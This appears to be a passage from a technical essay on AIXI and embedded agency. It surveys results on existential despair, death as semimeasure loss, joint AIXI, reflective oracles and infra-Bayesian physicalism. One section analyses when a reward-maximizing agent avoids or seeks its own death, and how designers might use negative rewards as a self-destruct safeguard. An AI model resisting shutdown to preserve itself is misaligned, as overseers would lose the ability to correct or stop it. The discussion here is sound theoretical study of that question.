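The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that AIXI might learn too much about its place in the world. *AIXI and Existential Despair* (Christiano 2011) describes an approximate AIXI in an indestructible box with an input wire and an output wire. The agent considers two models. In one, its choices determine the signals on the output wire, and physics governs everything else. The other ignores its choices and has physics govern everything, including the computer in the box. Both predict the same percepts, but the second model is about 10,000 bits shorter because it doesn't have to specify where the agent's choices enter the world, so it gets almost all the weight.

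An agent that believes its choices have no effect has no reason to prefer one to another. Its behavior would then depend on less likely models that are still shorter than the sensible one. In Christiano's deliberately silly example, the model says that the agent's outputs do nothing unless it sends a particular string of 19 digits, which earns a huge reward. The agent would try that string, then another, and behave erratically. Christiano considers this a worse failure than self-destruction.

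An approximation of AIXI might avoid this problem because it cannot simulate its own computer. It could then check the model in which its choices matter against nearly every output, but the purely physical model against only a few. Christiano does not trust this solution, partly because most of that difference would disappear if the agent could observe its own hardware. If he is right, the scanner that Xia wanted to point at AIXI's transistors could make the problem worse.

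Wyeth replies that Hutter's definition gives the environment program the actions as free input. Reading the actions from that input explains them perfectly as long as the actions AIXI sees match the ones it chose, and Wyeth considers this simpler than any physical explanation. However, Christiano's 10,000 bits are for connecting the input to the right wire, and it is not obvious that free input makes those bits unnecessary. A commenter gave a more direct answer for AIXI itself: no program can compute what AIXI does, so no purely physical program can reproduce its outputs. Christiano's worry is therefore more serious for approximations.

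Wyeth also argues that models in which AIXI's choices have no effect should cancel out, because they add the same amount to the value of every action. Even a small chance that choices matter is then enough to decide between actions. This argument works for the purely physical model but not for the one with the magic string. Another commenter suggested that for every model that rewards a string, an equally simple one punishes it. Christiano had already called it "outlandishly unlikely" that all the strange models would cancel, and neither side proved its point.

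### Wyeth's survey of the criticisms

In January 2025, Wyeth published a survey of the objections to AIXI. He accepts that AIXI is not an embedded agent and that a naive implementation would probably run into trouble, but he expects an "embarrassingly small modification" to fix or at least patch the problem. His candidates include Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy, and versions of AIXI that use reflective oracles.

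Wyeth is more dismissive of Soares's game against an opponent who reads the agent's code, because he thinks such situations almost never arise. Humans would do badly at it too. For example, if a doctor agreed to treat a patient only when a brain scan showed a certain pattern, most patients could not produce the pattern at will. They could at best direct their thoughts, and Wyeth suggests giving an AIXI approximation a similar ability by letting it choose some of its own computations as actions.

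Wyeth largely agrees with the critics about self-improvement. AIXI never edits its own code, and he accepts that the original model does not cover agents that do. He does not consider this a flaw in AIXI as a definition of optimal intelligence, since an already optimal agent has no need to improve. He also defends AIXI's dependence on its prior. The choice of universal machine builds in some knowledge, and if that knowledge is wrong, people can correct AIXI by giving it suitable data instead of leaving it to explore.

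According to its first title, the survey contained rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of AIXI. Wyeth later called that "a drastic overstatement" and wrote that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. He also now finds plausible a criticism he had dismissed as weak, Christiano's separate argument that civilizations inside simulated universes might manipulate the predictions of Solomonoff induction.

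Wyeth takes a similar position more recently in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026). He calls the objections about embedded agency strong, but thinks they may matter less if AI improves gradually than if a system suddenly rewrites itself. In July 2026 he helped announce AIXI Labs, a research organization built around the theory. The first open question on its list is how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

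## What has been proved about death and self-prediction

The 2014 posts and the replies to them contain almost no proofs. Since then, Hutter and others have proved theorems about two of the disputed questions: whether AIXI can expect its own death, and whether a version of AIXI can include itself in the world it predicts.

### Death as missing probability

When programs stop printing percepts, part of AIXI's probability goes missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this semimeasure loss as the probability that the agent dies. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the loss is

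```
L = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)
```

where e runs over the possible percepts. If there are two possible percepts, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying. The interpretation makes sense because the agent is only a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has nothing to work on, and the agent never acts again.

Death could also be defined as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues prove that each policy's value is the same under both definitions if the reward in that state is 0. The expected total weights each future reward by its probability, so neither a future without percepts nor an endless run of zero rewards adds anything. The theorem supports the AIXI specialist who saw no real difference between receiving no percepts and seeing a black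 screen forever, provided that the lowest possible reward is 0.

Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can reverse them because the value of death stays at 0. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can either press a button that will certainly kill it or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 at each. Living is worth 5, so it leaves the button alone. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −5, and the agent presses the button. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and it can still earn some reward, and seeks such a death if all rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safety device that would make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they admit that a suicidal agent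 is dangerous too.

When rewards range from 0 to 1, as is standard, death is the worst possible outcome. AIXI therefore has a motive to avoid the anvil if it predicts that the anvil will kill it.

### What survival teaches AIXI

AIXI learns about its environment from experience, and it never experiences its own death. Suppose a risky environment has a 10% chance of killing the agent at each step, while a safe environment produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills it. Each percept is 90% as likely in the risky environment as in the safe one, so each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9. After 20 steps, the odds have fallen to 0.9^20, or about 12%, of their starting value.

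If AIXI began with even odds and had no other hypotheses, its probability for the risky environment would drop from 50% to about 11%. Its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step would drop from 5% to about 1.1%, even though the chance is still 10% if the environment is the risky one.

Martin and colleagues prove that no observation can raise the odds an agent gives to a risky environment over its safe twin. They also prove that if AIXI keeps surviving in a computable risky environment, it eventually estimates a near-zero chance of dying at the next step.

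Anyone with the same prior and evidence should draw this conclusion, even though it looks like a fault. If 1000 agents start in the risky environment and 1000 in the safe one, about 122 of the first group and all of the second will be alive after 20 steps. A survivor that doesn't know which environment it is in should therefore assign an 11% probability to the risky one. Misplaced confidence this strong is also uncommon, because an agent in the risky environment has only a 12% chance of surviving long enough to acquire it.

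Avoiding a danger, by contrast, does not lead AIXI to conclude that it is immortal. In an example from the same paper, one action is always safe and another sends the agent off a cliff. If AIXI always takes the safe action, it sees what it would see if the cliff were harmless, so the odds it assigns to the cliff being deadly don't change, and it can go on believing that the cliff is deadly. It does become sure that it will live forever if it keeps taking the safe action.

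These results support Bensinger's claim that no experience could favor a program that predicts AIXI's death over an otherwise identical rival. They also show that surviving a risk lowers the odds of the program that predicted death. But they don't show that this program starts with less weight than its rival. If AIXI starts out believing that the cliff is probably fatal, it can keep believing this and act on it for as long as it exists.

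The starting weights still depend on the lengths of the programs. When death is possible but not certain, a programmer can turn any computable risky environment into its safe twin by adding an instruction that rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This instruction takes a fixed number of bits, however complicated the environment is. If it takes ten, the twin starts with 1/1024 of the risky program's weight and overtakes it after 66 survived steps, if each step carries a 10% risk of death. An agent would survive that long only about once in 1000 tries. When death is certain, there is no probability left to rescale, so the twin also has to specify what the agent sees after the fall. This favors Cyan's argument that the program denying death would be longer. The twin could still be shorter if the original program had a separate rule about death that a programmer could delete.

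Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, give a reason to expect such separate rules to be short. If someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera, the event "every pixel is black" is complicated to describe in terms of physics but very simple in terms of percepts. A program can therefore include a rule that the world changes whenever every pixel is black, adding only a few bits to its length. Such a rule could predict death or rule it out, so the example doesn't show which program is shorter. But it weakens the hope that AIXI will strongly prefer uniform physical laws to exceptions, which Cyan and Wyeth both relied on.

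### Whether missing probability tracks danger

AIXI's hypothesis space includes programs that stop printing because no algorithm can find and remove all of them. A program might stop printing because it is stuck in a loop, which has nothing to do with the agent being destroyed. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They find it equally natural to treat the loss as ignorance. On this view, the program has stopped making predictions, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation.

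One cautious way to calculate expected reward under such ignorance gives the same result as AIXI's standard formula, so AIXI may not behave any differently. It matters much more whether the missing probability increases near real dangers. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1, and another gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3. An agent whose missing probability did not reflect the danger would value the dangerous action at 2 and choose it.

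The conclusions about survival hold even if semimeasure loss does not correspond to danger. When the agent survives a risk, a program that represents death as an endless run of zero rewards also loses weight relative to an otherwise identical program in which the risk is not fatal.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, one that is part of the environment it models, but found none. So Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to build AIXI into its own model, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that print the agent's actions as well as its percepts. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that made that action likely, then predicts the next percept using the new weights. It therefore treats its own actions as evidence about what kind of world it is in.

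The way joint AIXI chooses actions may still be outside its hypothesis space, because that method is harder to compute than the programs joint AIXI considers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They consider a trivial environment where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule, but for some uncomputable sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next digit it receives will match the one it sent.

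Normalization, which rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, solves this problem. If joint AIXI gives the right digit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, with the rest missing, normalization raises the right digit's probability to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalization the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, whoever chooses the actions. They doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

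Their two results also show that semimeasure loss does not measure danger, at least in the copying environment. Normalization is enough to make the agent predict that environment correctly, so its original doubt must have consisted of missing probability, with hardly any probability on the wrong digit. Joint AIXI's semimeasure loss therefore keeps returning to a substantial level even though nothing in the game threatens the agent.

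A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions, so it might never produce the sequences that confuse it. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Researchers turned to more elaborate designs because they presumed it would fail, but nobody has proved that it would.

### Agents in their own hypothesis space

A program that tries to predict itself can run into a contradiction. If it predicts its next digit and then prints the opposite, any definite prediction will be wrong. A reflective oracle, a device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoids this by sometimes answering at random. The program uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to print a 1 than a 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints each digit half the time, and neither answer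 contradicts what the program does.

Reflective AIXI considers all programs that can consult such an oracle. It can itself run on a machine with the oracle, so it belongs to its own hypothesis space. It can also model another agent of its own kind, which two identical AIXItl agents could not do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that players whose beliefs cover all strategies of this kind learn to predict one another in a repeated game with known rules. Their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The construction is still not computable in the ordinary sense, but a computer can approximate it ever more closely, though there is no general way to compute how close the approximation is.

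Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues defined in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), predicts its own behavior for a different reason. The predictions replace AIXI's search through every possible future. Self-AIXI considers many policies it might be following and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. It then picks the best next action, assuming it will behave afterward as this mixture of policies predicts. Catt and colleagues prove that its behavior converges to AIXI's, given suitable classes of policies and environments, which reflective oracles can supply.

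Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) combines the two. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The paper proves that if an agent using these hypotheses plans fully ahead, and its beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about its surroundings, it acts exactly like an agent that models only its environment.

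Under a prior that favors short programs, an agent's beliefs about its own actions and its opponent's depend on each other. If both use the same 1000-bit procedure, a program can include it once and run it for both, which takes about 1000 bits instead of 2000. The agent's own actions are then evidence about its opponent's. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent that is 90% confident its opponent will make the same choice values cooperation at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defection at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it cooperates.

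This partly answers Bensinger's complaint that AIXI cannot apply what it learns about others to itself. But it also worsens AIXI's tendency to stay biased by an unlucky prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for almost any fixed policy, an agent can have beliefs that make it stick to that policy, because it would take any departure as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

### Damage, upgrades and bridges

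The critics wanted an agent that understands what can happen to its hardware, which takes more than predicting its own actions. In the earlier example of the robot and the magnet, AIXI overvalued the magnet because it assumed it would keep choosing well with a scrambled computer. Self-AIXI could avoid this mistake because it uses a prediction of its later behavior. But it learns about its policy only from its own actions, so its computer might have to be scrambled and repaired before it could learn how magnets affect its behavior.

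An agent of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe might learn this by watching a magnet scramble a similar robot, since one short program could account for both machines. This would help only if the agent planned just a few steps ahead and then relied on predictions of its own behavior, as Self-AIXI does. No theorem shows that it would learn this in time. An appendix to their paper lists what a theory of embedded intelligence should achieve. The hypothesis space must contain every universe that results when an allowed policy meets an allowed environment, and the allowed policies must include the agent's own. The new agents meet these requirements, at least to any desired degree of approximation. But the list deliberately excludes policies that the agent or the environment modifies, so it does not cover a magnet that scrambles the robot.

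The theory of upgrades is no more advanced. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they see its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation because it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. Meulemans and colleagues list safe self-modification as an open problem. Their agents also have to share the same oracle, so part of the agents' agreement about one another comes from an external source.

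All these agents derived from AIXI have a fixed bridge between the world and the agent's experience. A universe program outputs the agent's percepts in a known format, so the agent never has to work out which physical object is its camera. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) keeps this feature. It defines a joint model, inspired by embedded agency, that treats two histories as the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future actions and observations. This model describes how the agent and its environment behave together, but takes the actions and observations as given.

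Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone much further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world, so the world can erase or rewrite it like any other bits. Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be clearly useful as a theory of intelligence.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel propose as a formal theory of naturalized induction, deals with the bridge directly. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the outputs of computer programs, without mentioning the agent's senses. The agent finds itself in such a world by looking for places where its own source code is running. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the world is running a program if different outputs from that program would make the world look different. If a world would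 look different depending on what the agent's code does after seeing a red room, then the agent exists in that world and sees a red room there. This answers Yudkowsky's demand for a way to identify the agent's computation in the world, and it allows for worlds in which that computation stops. The method uses sets of probability distributions because a single distribution would imply that almost every program is always running. It also requires that the agent never prefer the universe to run fewer computations. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knows of has strange philosophical consequences. In a review a year later, she reported little progress on the open problems but still called the theory her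 best guess about naturalized induction.
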